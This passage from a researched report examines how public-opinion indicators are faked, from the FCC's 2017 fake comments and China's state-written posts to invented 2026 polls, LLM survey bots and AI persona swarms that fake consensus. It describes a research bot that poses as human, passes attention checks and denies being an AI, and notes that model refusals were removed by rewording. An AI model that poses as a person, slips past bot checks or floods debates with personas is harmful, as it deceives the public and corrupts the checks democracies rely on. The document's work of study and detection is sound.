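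Expert ratings can be distorted too. If American officials really do become less sure of a critical report when a friendly observer contradicts it, experts who judge a country from far away may too. Experts who live in the country know more, but the government can threaten them. The Doing Business affair also shows that managers can change a score after the experts have done their work, and that outsiders will struggle to notice the change when the score rests on judgement. V-Dem publishes every expert's answers without their names, which makes such changes harder to hide.

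The number of times a government has lost an election and left office is the hardest count to game, since a ruler can't easily fake a defeat without giving up the power he wants to keep. Orbán's defeat in 2026 is much better evidence that Hungarians could remove him than any number of registered parties would have been. But it came after 16 years, and V-Dem had stopped classifying Hungary as a democracy well before then. A long wait for such a defeat also doesn't prove that elections are unfair. Botswana has held competitive elections since the 1960s, and its ruling party first lost one in 2024.

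## Fake public comments in the United States and state-written posts in China

Inventing individual citizens is cheaper for a government than founding a friendly civic group, which needs members and a rented office. Officials who invite public comments also rarely check who wrote them.

US federal agencies must publish most new rules in draft, accept comments from anyone and consider them before deciding. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) followed this procedure to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies more for faster service. It received more than 22 million comments, a record. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

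### Who sent the 18 million fake comments

| Source | Comments | Position on repeal | Names on the comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign funded by the broadband industry | Over 8.5 million | For | Real people, without their consent |
| A 19-year-old student in California | Over 7.7 million | Against | Invented by software |
| Unknown | Over 1.6 million | Against | Many with addresses outside the US |
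| Everyone else | About 4 million | Both | Not identified as fake |

Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on its campaign, or about 50 cents per fake comment. The campaign also sent half a million fake letters to Congress. Internal documents show that its organisers wanted to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal.

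The campaign used six lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details and sell them. They were supposed to recruit supporters with prizes such as gift cards, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), but several fabricated people's consent instead.

One advertising company claimed that its ads had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to sign. Investigators found that it had copied about 1.4 million of the names from hacked records posted online in 2016. It had taken most of the rest from a list it supplied for an earlier FCC proceeding. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* identifies the company as LCX Digital, which BuzzFeed reporters had investigated in 2019. LCX was the last in a chain of contractors and subcontractors. If the sponsors believed they were paying for willing supporters, the contractors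 cheated them as well as the FCC.

The broadband companies paid no penalty because James found no evidence that they knew of the fraud directly, although the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs. Three lead generators that had supplied over 5.3 million of the fake comments agreed to pay more than $4.4 million, or about 83 cents per comment. Two of them had also used the same fraud on other agencies and on lawmakers, according to Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments* (2021). In 2023 three more firms, including LCX, agreed to pay $615,000.

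### What the genuine comments showed

The two sides had nearly equal numbers of fake comments, which made the total close to useless as a measure of public opinion. Opponents of the repeal would have made up about 61% of the total if all of the roughly 4 million other commenters had opposed it, and still about 42% if all of them had supported it.

In 2018, Ryan Singel, a researcher at Stanford University, tried to recover what real people had said by setting aside form letters and duplicates. About 800,000 originally worded comments remained, and 99.7% of them opposed the repeal of net neutrality rules. Original wording was a fairly good sign of a human author in 2017. But Singel's filter also removed comments from real people who had signed form letters, and people who write their own comments tend to feel strongly about the issue.

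A University of Maryland survey that December gave registered voters the arguments for and against the repeal, and 83% opposed it. This is better evidence of what the public wanted, because the respondents weren't self-selected. The gap between 83% and 99.7% shows that a comment count can exaggerate public opposition even with the fakes removed.

The FCC voted three to two for repeal that month. The law requires an agency to respond to serious arguments in the comments, but the agency doesn't have to follow the majority.

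### Posts by local officials in China

In December 2014 an anonymous blogger published two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. Government employees had been posting on social media as if they were ordinary citizens, then sending the office copies as proof of their work. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) extracted 43,757 of these posts and matched 99.3% of them to more than 200 government offices.

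Chinese internet users call such writers the "50 cent party", after a rumour that they earn half a yuan per post. King and colleagues found no sign of such payments and think the work is probably part of the employees' normal jobs.

King and colleagues read 200 randomly chosen leaked posts and found none that argued with anyone or taunted foreign countries. Most scholars and journalists had assumed that the writers of such posts defend the government in arguments. King and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the posts in the archive were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and gratitude to revolutionary martyrs. Among posts by people whom other users had accused of belonging to the 50 cent party, they found that 65% did argue or taunt. Many of the accused were probably just people who agreed with the government.

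The posts came in bursts. On the day of deadly riots in Xinjiang in 2013, the Zhanggong office reported to its superiors at 8 p.m. that it had produced hundreds of posts on subjects like local economic development and President Xi Jinping's "China Dream". King and colleagues infer that the aim is to distract people from events that could bring crowds into the streets. The bursts after riots fit this explanation, but other bursts fell on public holidays and may have been routine propaganda. The researchers couldn't measure whether the posts distracted anyone.

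### The estimate of 448 million posts a year

King and colleagues also looked beyond Zhanggong. They searched Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, for accounts that had ten or fewer followers and had commented on or forwarded a county government's posts. In a random sample of 100 counties, 64% of these accounts' posts were cheerleading and 4% were argumentative.

They then messaged some of these accounts, posing as ordinary citizens, and asked in a flattering way whether the owner had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official term for such work. Of those who replied, 59% said yes, compared with 57% of writers known from the leak and 19% of users who probably had no connection to it. This is good evidence that the search found mostly people who do this work, though only 6.5% of those contacted replied.

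The estimate for the whole country takes four steps:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in Zhanggong in a year | 30,215 leaked posts × (1,031 suspected accounts ÷ 202 leaked ones) | 154,216 |
| Posts per internet user there | 154,216 ÷ 290,446 users | 0.531 |
| Posts in Jiangxi | 0.531 × 20.05 million users | 10.65 million |
| Posts in China | (10.65 million ÷ 14.68 million users) × 617.58 million users | 448 million |

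The last two steps use different numbers of internet users for Jiangxi. If both used 20.05 million, the national estimate would fall to about 328 million.

The choice of year affects the estimate even more. More than 18,000 of the 30,215 posts came from a single festival, Qingming, when families tend their relatives' graves. The archive contains only about 13,500 posts from the following nine and a half months, an annual rate of roughly 17,000. An estimate scaled up from that period would be more than 40% lower.

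Zhanggong may also be unusual. Mao Zedong's communists governed it in the 1930s, so its officials have more martyrs to write about than officials in most other places. King and colleagues mention this history and add that the police and the Communist Youth League may run different kinds of operations. They give no margin of error, but they state every assumption so that others can change it. The evidence supports a total in the hundreds of millions, but the finding that the posts avoid argument is better supported than any particular total.

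Slightly more than half of the posts appear on government websites, where they make up a large share of the comments. The other 212 million or so are spread among about 80 billion posts a year on commercial sites, or roughly one in 380. (King and colleagues give one in 178, apparently because they divided by all 448 million.)

State-written posts in China rarely contain arguments, so they leave the balance of online praise and criticism of a particular policy mostly intact. King and colleagues think the central government wants to preserve this balance because complaints help it judge local leaders, who have their own reasons to report false figures. Online opinion is much less useful for predicting protests, because censors delete posts that could start one.

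The balance of opinion also depends on which website a researcher reads. The Global Times, a party newspaper, defended public opinion guidance in an editorial about this research. Among the comments that took a position, 82% on the newspaper's site supported the practice, compared with 30% on Weibo.

### Russian accounts on both sides of American arguments

Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg financed by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, did join arguments, often on both sides. Its employees posed as American activists for black rights and as defenders of the police. In May 2016, people attended two opposing rallies that its Facebook pages had called for the same time outside an Islamic centre in Houston. The page Heart of Texas called the protest against Islam, and United Muslims of America called the rally to defend it.

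A researcher who counted such pages would have overestimated how many Americans were organising against each other, even if the counts for the two sides were equal. But a large number of accounts does not prove much influence. Gregory Eady and colleagues reported in 2023 that 1% of the American Twitter users they studied accounted for 70% of exposure to the agency's posts in 2016. They found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. Their study covers only Twitter and one election.

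### Language models and letters to officials

The Russian agency and the Chinese offices needed employees to write their posts. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, showed that software could do it. He used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health programme for the poor, and submitted them. They made up more than half of all the comments received. He then told the government so that it could remove them. When he asked people to tell the model's comments from human ones, they did no better than chance.

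In a 2020 experiment, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner had students write letters on six issues, including gun control and taxes, and used those letters to train GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, to write more. They sent 32,000 emails, half written by students and half by GPT-3, to over 7,000 state legislators, according to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*.

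Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* reports that response rates differed by only 2% overall, and not at all on three of the issues. A reply doesn't prove that anyone believed the letter, since an office may send everybody a standard answer. Some legislators told the researchers that they recognise fakes by the lack of local detail, which newer models can easily add, or because they know most of the names in a small district.

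### The campaign against Southern California's clean-air rules

In June 2025 the board of greater Los Angeles's air-quality regulator voted 7 to 5 to reject rules that would have put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while an item on its agenda usually attracts fewer than ten comments. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) revealed that all these emails came through CiviClick, a company that calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran the campaign and would not say who paid for it. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility.

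The regulator's staff contacted 172 of the people named on the emails. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the message. Staff also found several emails that came from one CiviClick address under different names, and one that thanked the agency's own head for opposing a rule his staff had drafted, according to Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*

This evidence justifies an investigation, but it doesn't show how many of the emails were fake. Even if the five were a random sample, the share of people who knew nothing about the emails could be from about 15% to 95%. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, suggested that the three might have forgotten. He says his company contacted more than half a million people. If so, 20,000 messages would be about one for every 25 people contacted, which is possible without fraud. The Los Angeles Times opinion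 piece *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) is therefore premature in treating the whole batch as fake.

No one has shown that AI wrote the emails. Clevinger denies it, though he confirms that CiviClick offers AI tools to its clients. The headline of Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* presents both the authorship and the effect as settled. Insiders at the agency thought the emails influenced the board, and the vote was close enough that a small influence could have changed the outcome. But the board had other reasons to hesitate, including opposition from almost 40 local governments and a federal prosecutor's threat to sue.

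Similar complaints have come from other places:

- Around San Francisco, ten people disowned emails against clean-air rules sent in their names through Speak4, another platform that advertises its use of AI. Chevron had given $150,000 to the group accused of running the campaign, according to Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*. The group claimed victory after regulators recommended a delay.
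- In North Carolina, two county commissioners answered CiviClick emails supporting a gas pipeline, and the constituents named on them had no idea what they were talking about.
- In New Mexico, people who had met canvassers for a data centre later found their names on letters supporting its air-quality permits. By August 2026 the state knew of about 42 suspect comments among more than 17,500, and its attorney general was investigating, according to KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026).

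The New Mexico case apparently needed no AI. The count of 42 comments is a minimum because it includes only those that somebody noticed and reported.

### What a comment count can show

When writing to a regulator took an evening, each letter showed that somebody cared enough about the issue to write it. At 50 cents a comment, a large number of comments may show only that somebody had money to spend. Even in an honest campaign, a company that can afford to contact half a million people will appear to have more supporters than a neighbourhood group that contacts five hundred, whatever the public thinks.

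Schneier on Security's *AIs and Fake Comments* (2021) argues that investigators caught the 2017 fraud because it was crude, and that AI can now produce convincing comments in bulk. The argument is right about the wording, and Singel's filter would probably fail today. But investigators also traced names to a stolen list, which they could have done however well the comments were written. Comments from invented people are harder to expose because no real person can complain that their name was used.

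New Mexico now emails commenters to ask whether they sent the comment. This should catch a campaign that uses a real person's name and address, but it won't catch one that supplies its own email addresses and answers the messages.

An agency could also contact a random sample of commenters by phone or post. About 100 replies would be enough to estimate the share of fakes to within ten percentage points, if the people who reply are typical. At the response rate in Los Angeles, the agency would have to contact about 3,440 people to get that many replies, which is a lot of work but feasible for a rule affecting millions.

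A single comment can still give an agency useful information. If a plumber explains that heat pumps won't fit in many older flats, the agency can check whether he is right, whether or not a chatbot helped him write it. To find out how many residents share his objection, the agency would do better to survey a random sample, as the Maryland researchers did in 2017.

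## Invented polls and AI systems that answer surveys

A survey of a random sample is a better guide to public opinion than a count of comments, but only if the pollster actually interviewed people. In 2026 two American organisations admitted that they had published election polls without interviewing anyone. Median Strategies operated for about a week in August. Wedgewood Polls operated from June to October and got its figures into several of the country's main polling databases.

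### Two pollsters without respondents

Median published three polls, on the Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin, the race for governor of Nevada and the mayoral election in Los Angeles. The Wisconsin poll appeared the day before the vote and showed Francesca Hong 23 points ahead of David Crowley, who then beat her by half a point. More reputable polls had also shown Hong leading by about 20 points, according to Bruce Murphy of the local site Urban Milwaukee, so the miss did not prove fraud.

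The Los Angeles poll put Mayor Karen Bass about 12 points ahead of Nithya Raman. Bass's campaign shared it as evidence that she was "gaining momentum", and the California Post covered it, according to AP's *Fake polling from mysterious company highlights danger of unvetted election surveys* (2026). After questions from the Los Angeles Times, Median admitted on 17 August that it had made up the results.

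The major aggregators, which collect and often average other people's polls, had no Median polls to remove. The New York Times and FiftyPlusOne, a polling and forecasting site, had asked Median who ran it and how it worked. Median didn't answer, so they left its polls out.

Wedgewood got further because it did answer, giving FiftyPlusOne the names of two men and a description of its methods. Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026) write in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data* that they independently confirmed that one of the men had worked in polling. They saw nothing odd in Wedgewood's story because pollsters often leave a firm, start their own and pay for a few surveys to build a reputation. The New York Times also asked about staff, methods and funding before it listed the polls.

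| | Median Strategies | Wedgewood Polls |
|---|---|---|
| Active | August 2026 | June to October 2026 |
| Races | Wisconsin, Nevada, Los Angeles | Contests in many states, including Michigan and Mississippi |
| Repeated by | Bass's campaign, the California Post, polling accounts on social media | Newsweek, The Hill, Breitbart and others |
| Polls that aggregators removed | None, because the main ones never listed any | 15 by The New York Times, 17 by Decision Desk HQ |
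| Admitted fabrication after | Questions from the Los Angeles Times | FiftyPlusOne's investigation |

UA.News' *Wedgewood Polls admits using fabricated data in the US* reports two earlier warnings about the firm. In July a Washington Monthly columnist called its first poll "extremely flawed", and in August another outlet pointed out that its website gave no staff names, phone number or location. But an honest new firm can also publish a flawed first poll and leave these details off its website.

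FiftyPlusOne exposed the fraud by commissioning its own poll for comparison. After a tip that Wedgewood's data might be fake, the researchers asked for the individual responses behind its Mississippi Senate poll. Wedgewood sent a file that it said came from Pollfish, an online survey platform. The sample resembled the state's electorate more closely than the researchers expected from Pollfish, so they had the same questionnaire run there. Ynetnews' *‘It killed us’* reports that the identifying codes and response times in the two files followed different patterns. When FiftyPlusOne asked for comment, Wedgewood admitted in a public statement that it had invented most of its data.

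Wedgewood's percentages alone would probably not have revealed that its polls were fake. The Western Journal's *Polling Group Trusted by Mainstream Outlets Admits Its Polls Were Fake* (2026) quotes a post in which the forecaster Nate Silver found that the polls were only about one point better for Democrats than the consensus. Anyone can read other pollsters' results and publish something similar. A future forger can also learn from this case and copy the codes and response times.

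Earlier forgers were sometimes so careless that outsiders could catch them from published tables. In 2010 three analysts examined weekly polls by the firm Research 2000 and compared the percentages of men and women who viewed each politician favourably. The two percentages should both be even, or both odd, about half the time, but this happened in 776 of 778 pairs. Daily Kos, the blog that had paid for the polls, called them fraudulent.

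Median and Wedgewood both said they had been testing how easily fake polls spread. The man behind Median, a recent graduate, told The Guardian the same, according to Amuse on X's *Manipulated Polls Always Tried to Move Elections*. This may be true, but both made the claim only after someone started asking difficult questions. Wedgewood had also collected money from donors to pay for polls, which is hard to reconcile with a harmless test of journalists' standards.

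### A pollster who changed real answers

The Public Sentiment Institute, which worked in Florida, surveyed real people but changed some of their answers. In its August 2026 review of its polls on the Republican primary for governor, it admitted that its analysts had counted some of Jay Collins's supporters as supporters of James Fishback because Collins had done better in the data than they thought plausible. FiftyPlusOne quotes the admission and reports that Fishback's campaign had paid the institute $1,575 in June for polling, and that the institute had not disclosed the payment.

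Switching a respondent from one candidate to the other changes the gap between them by two votes, so switching 25 people in a poll of 500 turns a tie into a ten-point lead. The institute called the switching an error of judgement, and its analysts may really have distrusted their data, as Nézőpont's did in Hungary. But the change favoured a client, and FiftyPlusOne banned the institute permanently.

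This kind of distortion is harder to detect than Wedgewood's because the interviews took place, the platform could confirm them, and the codes and response times would be genuine. To detect it, an outsider would need the answers from before the analysts changed them.

### What the invented polls changed

In late June, Wedgewood put Mallory McMorrow, a candidate in Michigan's Democratic Senate primary, at 9%, with Abdul El-Sayed at 46% and Haley Stevens at 39%. McMorrow left the race on 5 July. After the admission, she wrote that the poll "killed us". She said it had contradicted her campaign's own polling, and that after it appeared, donations dried up and reporters kept asking when she would drop out. Jennifer Holdsworth, who ran a political action committee supporting her, said several donors had cited the poll as a reason to stop giving.

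Both women have an interest in blaming the poll, but the effect they describe is plausible. Other polls also showed McMorrow behind, and her side was being outspent by about $80 million, so she might have left anyway. Business Standard's *Fake poll on US midterm elections spooks media houses, politicians* overstates the case by saying that Wedgewood "forced" her to withdraw. Dated donation records could test part of her account. A sharp fall in McMorrow's donations just after the poll, with no similar fall in Stevens's, would support it.

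Removing the polls had little effect on forecasts. Decision Desk HQ said its projected seat totals and chances of control did not change. The Economist's estimate of the Democrats' chance in Mississippi fell from 7.1% to 5.5%, according to Blaze News' *'DON'T TRUST THE POLLS'* (2026). El-Sayed's lead in Silver's Michigan average fell from 3.6 points to 3.0, partly because Silver added a new, genuine poll at the same time.

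Averaging polls reduces the effect of a fake one. If one poll in ten is wrong by five points and all ten count equally, the average moves by half a point. But in a primary, such as McMorrow's, donors and reporters may have only two or three recent polls to look at, so a single fake matters much more.

Election bettors may also react to a single poll. Within fifteen minutes of Median's Los Angeles post, the price of a bet on Bass rose from about 63 to 65 cents on Kalshi, a prediction market. Six minutes after the post, around twenty accounts on Polymarket, another prediction market, bought thousands of contracts in her favour. Median said nobody involved held bets on its races. There is no proof that anyone used the polls to make money, but there had been so little trading on the race that a few buyers could move the price.

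The scandal also gave politicians an argument against real polls. President Trump said it confirmed what he has "had to deal with, right from the beginning", according to Gulf News' *‘Fake’ pollsters hit US midterms*. UA.News' *Wedgewood Polls admits fabricating US polling data* (2026) reports that University of Washington researchers found posts that cited the fake polls as a reason to distrust all polls, even those in which Democrats had a real chance of winning. Federal Communications Commission chair Brendan Carr warned broadcasters that airing fake polls could endanger their licences. Another commissioner, Anna Gomez, objected that stations should not suffer for reporting a published poll in good faith. Carr's warning could make stations wary of any surprising poll, because they can't be certain in advance which ones are fake.

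### Software that takes surveys

An honest pollster can also publish false results if some of its respondents are software. A synthetic respondent is a language model that answers a survey, either posing as a person or openly standing in for one. Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built one that posed as a person to test whether surveys could detect it (*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, 2025).

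His program received a new identity for each survey, with an age, sex, race, education, income and home state drawn at random to resemble the American population. It tracked its earlier answers so that later ones would be consistent with them. Most of the tests used o4-mini, an OpenAI model that newer models have since surpassed.

The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which pollsters use to catch bots and careless people. When asked to reveal whether it was human, it always gave the human answer, as did most of the other models Westwood tried. Its answers also suited the identities it took on. It named 95.5% of state capitals correctly when posing as people with a postgraduate degree, but only 30% when posing as people who had not finished high school.

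Each completed survey cost about five cents, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys Scientists*, whereas a person typically earns $1.50 for one. Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 false responses, costing from 50 cents to $2.60, would have changed the leader in seven major national polls before the 2024 presidential election.

Those numbers are small because the polls were close. In a poll of 1,500 people, a one-point lead is 15 people, and 16 false responses for the other candidate reverse it. Such a lead is well within the margin of error, so careful readers would not have relied on it anyway. Turning it into a ten-point lead for the other candidate would take about 184 false responses, or 11% of the enlarged sample. That still costs less than $10, but the pollster would have a better chance of noticing. (Real polls also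 weight their respondents, so some fakes would count for more than others.)

### How many respondents are fake

Westwood's results show what software can do once it reaches a questionnaire, but to distort a published poll it also has to get into the sample. That is easy when anyone can join the survey and hard when pollsters invite people at random. Westwood calculated that polls could be flipped this way, and he does not claim that anyone has flipped a real one.

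Evidence about real panels is less precise. Westwood cites an estimate by the data-quality firm Research Defender that 31% of raw survey responses are fraudulent, but that figure includes every kind of fraud, and pollsters remove some of it before they publish. In 2024, 34.3% of people in a sample from Prolific, a site that recruits survey participants, said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. These people may still have chosen their own answers to multiple-choice questions. Westwood thinks fully automated fraud probably happens too, but says researchers lacked a precise measure of it.

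Money is reason enough to expect some. Someone who collects $1.50 for a survey that costs five cents to complete makes a profit whatever the answers are. Such a person has no reason to favour a candidate, but the false answers still affect the result. If f is the share of respondents who are fake:

reported share = (1 − f) × true share + f × share among the fakes

The table shows the effect when one respondent in ten is fake.

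| True share who say yes | Fakes who say yes | Reported share |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | All of them | 46% |
| 40% | Half of them | 41% |
| 1% | Half of them | 5.9% |

Fake respondents that answer at random hardly change the result for a common opinion, but they make a rare opinion look six times as common as it is. The indicators most at risk are therefore those that count extreme views and unusual behaviour.

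Pollsters had this problem before language models were widely available. In 2022 the Pew Research Center asked people in an opt-in online survey whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of those under 30 said yes. In December 2023 another opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew then put the question to its own panel, whose members it recruits by post from randomly chosen addresses, and 3% agreed. People clicking through surveys for money can produce results like these without any AI.

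Pew's comparison can also be used to measure the problem. Counting detected fakes leaves out those that go undetected, and Westwood's fake respondents passed almost every standard check. Asking the same question at the same time in an open panel and a random sample shows how far off the open panel is, although some of the difference will come from real people with unusual habits or views.

### Asking a model instead of people

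Some researchers and companies openly use language models as substitutes for survey respondents, a practice called silicon sampling. They describe a person to the model, such as a 45-year-old nurse in Ohio who votes Republican, and ask it to answer as she would. They repeat this with many descriptions and add up the answers. This costs very little, and they don't have to persuade anyone to take part.

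In 2024 the political scientist James Bisbee and his co-authors compared ChatGPT's answers with those from a long-running American election survey. They had the model imitate the survey's respondents and rate how warmly they felt towards various social groups. The average ratings were close to the real ones, but the simulated people differed from each other much less than real people do, and the links between their traits and their opinions were often wrong. The results also changed when the researchers slightly reworded the instructions or repeated the same ones three months later.

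That last finding is a serious problem for an indicator, because people mostly use indicators to track change. If simulated trust in the courts drops by five points between March and June, the public may have changed its mind or the company may have updated the model. An outsider can't tell which happened without interviewing people.

Later work has given the models far more information about each person. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues built simulations of about 1,000 Americans from two-hour interviews. The simulations predicted people's answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. In 2025 Tianyi Peng and colleagues tested a similar idea in 19 new studies, with less success. The correlation between people's answers and those of their simulated twins averaged about 0.2, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is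 no relationship. Detailed personal data improved predictions of how people differ from each other, but did little to improve predictions of the population's average. Models have improved since then, but testing a new one in the same way still requires interviewing people.

A model's answer depends first on its training data. It has learned from text which words tend to follow others, so when it is asked to answer as a nurse in Ohio, it draws on text by and about nurses and Ohioans, which favours typical answers. In Westwood's trials, 94.3% of the invented people over 65 owned their homes, and none of those under 30 did. In reality, many older Americans rent and some in their twenties own.

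An AI system's answers also depend on its developer. After the first stage of training, companies train the model further to give answers they consider helpful and acceptable. Westwood asked his program whether it agreed with a set of statements that measure how much a person would like to see society's institutions destroyed. It never agreed with two of them, whichever identity it had, probably because its developer had trained it to avoid endorsing such things. A small change to the instructions removed the refusals. Anyone who published the original answers as a poll would have reported that no Americans held these views, and readers could not have known that the figure came from a company's safety policy.

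These weaknesses are worst in the societies that most need an indicator, such as dictatorships. A model trained on what people there say in public can reproduce their public preferences, but not the private ones they never wrote down. A government that runs its own model could also change the simulated public's answers without pressuring any respondents. Models can help researchers test a questionnaire or guess what a survey will find, but a simulated public is only as independent a check on the powerful as the company or state that trained the model.

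### Comparing the remedies

Pollsters can keep most false respondents out by choosing whom to ask, which costs more than letting people volunteer.

| Method | Whom it can reach | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open online panel | Internet users who sign up | Lowest | Software can sign up too |
| Verified panel | People willing to join and prove who they are | Moderate | Members can let a chatbot answer, and identity checks put some people off |
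| Address-based sample | Almost every household | High, for letters, reminders and payments | Slow, and many people don't reply |
| Interviews in person | Almost everyone, including people without internet access | Highest, for trained staff and travel | Interviewers can invent interviews, and people may be less frank |

An address-based sample is hard to attack because nobody can volunteer for it. The United States has about 130 million households. If a pollster writes to 10,000 of them at random, someone who secretly controls 1,000 addresses would receive, on average, one letter in about thirteen such surveys, and would have no realistic chance of adding 184 false responses. A genuine recipient may still hand the questionnaire to a chatbot, but each household can distort only one response.

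None of these methods would have stopped Wedgewood, which could have claimed to use any of them. A different remedy for fake pollsters is to publish the individual records behind each result. This costs little, but it may expose respondents whose age, town and job identify them, and a firm can invent records as well as percentages, as Wedgewood showed. Aggregators could get better evidence by asking the survey platform, instead of the pollster, to confirm that it ran the survey and to supply the original answers. Unless the platform was part of the fraud, that would catch firms that invented a survey or changed the answers afterwards, as the Public Sentiment Institute did.

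The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) asks its members to disclose their methods, and it condemned Median's fabrication (AAPOR, 2026). But disclosure only helps if someone checks it. Mary Radcliffe, who vets polls for FiftyPlusOne, told AP that Median might have passed if it had sent plausible answers to her questions. Two months later, Wedgewood's admission showed that her site had listed a firm that sent such answers. Commissioning a second poll on the same platform is a much stronger test, and an aggregator could do it for a few new pollsters chosen at random each year.

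Some protections against fake respondents make people more afraid to answer honestly. A Russian who has to show her passport before joining a panel will be less willing to say she distrusts the president, and Russian pollsters find that people express more loyalty when interviewed in person. A pollster in such a country may do better to select people at random and let them answer in private, even though the pollster then can't be sure who filled in the form.

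## AI personas and what online opinion can still show

A pollster can choose whom to interview, but anyone can join an online debate, and one person can open many accounts. People still use these debates to judge which views are common, which are gaining support, and which others can state safely. Knowing what others can say safely is especially valuable where people hide their opinions, because someone who sees hundreds of strangers criticise a policy learns that she may be able to criticise it too.

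These conclusions are sound only if the speakers are independent. Suppose 1,000 people discuss a new law on a forum, with 600 against it and 400 for it. An operator who likes the law then adds 300 accounts that support it. The visible split becomes 600 against and 700 for, so supporters appear to be the majority although nobody has changed their mind. The 300 new accounts all express one operator's opinion, but a reader counts them as 300 separate people.

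The operator needed only 201 accounts to overturn the majority, one more than the gap between the two sides. A majority in a real debate can be easier to overturn because many users read without posting. If only one in ten of these 1,000 people posts, the visible split is 60 to 40, and 21 extra accounts reverse it.

The extra accounts could be AI personas, which look like people but post text written by a language model. A model can write for thousands of accounts at once and give each its own style and life story.

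### The forecast of synthetic consensus

The best-known warning about AI personas is *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in *Science* by 22 researchers (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026). They define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. Older bots mostly repeated the same messages on a schedule, which made them easier to spot.

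Their main concern is synthetic consensus, an appearance of wide agreement that one operator has produced. The argument has four steps:

1. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, and they give more weight to agreement between people who have nothing to do with each other.
2. An operator places personas in many separate communities, where each persona picks up the local slang and concerns.
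3. Members see the same view coming from apparently unconnected people, including political opponents, and conclude that most people share it.
4. Some members adopt the view or pass it on, so real people join the false majority.

Schroeder and colleagues separate what had already happened by January 2026 from what they expected.

| Already observed | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Deepfakes (realistic fake recordings) appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States | One operator directs thousands of personas that coordinate with little supervision |
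| Language models changed people's beliefs in laboratory experiments | Personas create an appearance of agreement across political camps |
| The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies would collect them as training data | Personas test many versions of a message on real users and spread the ones that work |

They call the harms to democracy "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms reward and moderate posts. The best-known evidence against these claims is the finding that posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency had no detectable effect on opinions in 2016. They argue that cost and slow pace limited operations run by people, and that AI can remove those limits. This only partly answers the evidence, because AI saves an operator wages but doesn't supply an audience. A new persona has no followers,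 and a thousand new personas who follow only each other reach no one else.

There is now some evidence for one of the forecasts. In September 2026 The New York Times reported that groups in China, Iran and Israel had used open-source AI to run thousands of autonomous accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT*. The accounts needed only limited human input, according to *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026). Operators therefore build such systems, but the number of accounts doesn't show whether anybody believed them.

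### Whether readers and software can recognise AI posts

Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) tested in *The Collective Turing Test* whether people can recognise an AI-written group discussion. They took real conversations from Reddit and had Meta's Llama 3 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o write artificial ones of the same length in response to the same posts. Participants saw one of each side by side and had to pick the human one. After removing people who failed attention checks, the researchers had 1,205 answers from 203 participants.

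Participants chose correctly 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They did better against GPT-4o (66%) than against Llama 3 (56%). Bouleimen and colleagues point out that the 39% error rate is above the 30% often treated as the pass mark in Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for human. But that comparison makes the models look more convincing than they were, because random guessing between two options would produce an error rate of about 50%.

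The readers who did best mentioned tone most often, such as a lack of sarcasm and humour, but also formal language and too much agreement. An operator could correct some of these flaws, since the researchers gave the models only a simple instruction to behave like Reddit users. Readers of a real forum also have a harder task, because nobody tells them that one of two conversations is fake.

Both models date from 2024, and the far more capable models released since are not necessarily better at imitating a forum. Llama 3 did better than GPT-4o here, perhaps because GPT-4o had more training as a polite assistant. How an operator adapts a model may matter more than how new it is.

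Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, tested this with fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on examples of the desired style. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini and two small Llama models on up to 2,000 real tweets each. Fine-tuning each model cost between 3 cents and $26 and took at most three hours. The models then wrote tweets on divisive subjects such as abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine. Humans had written half the tweets in every test, so guessing would again be right 50% of the time.

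| Who or what judged the tweets | Ordinary GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Best detector, trained on tweets from the same model | 99.9% correct | 71.6% correct |
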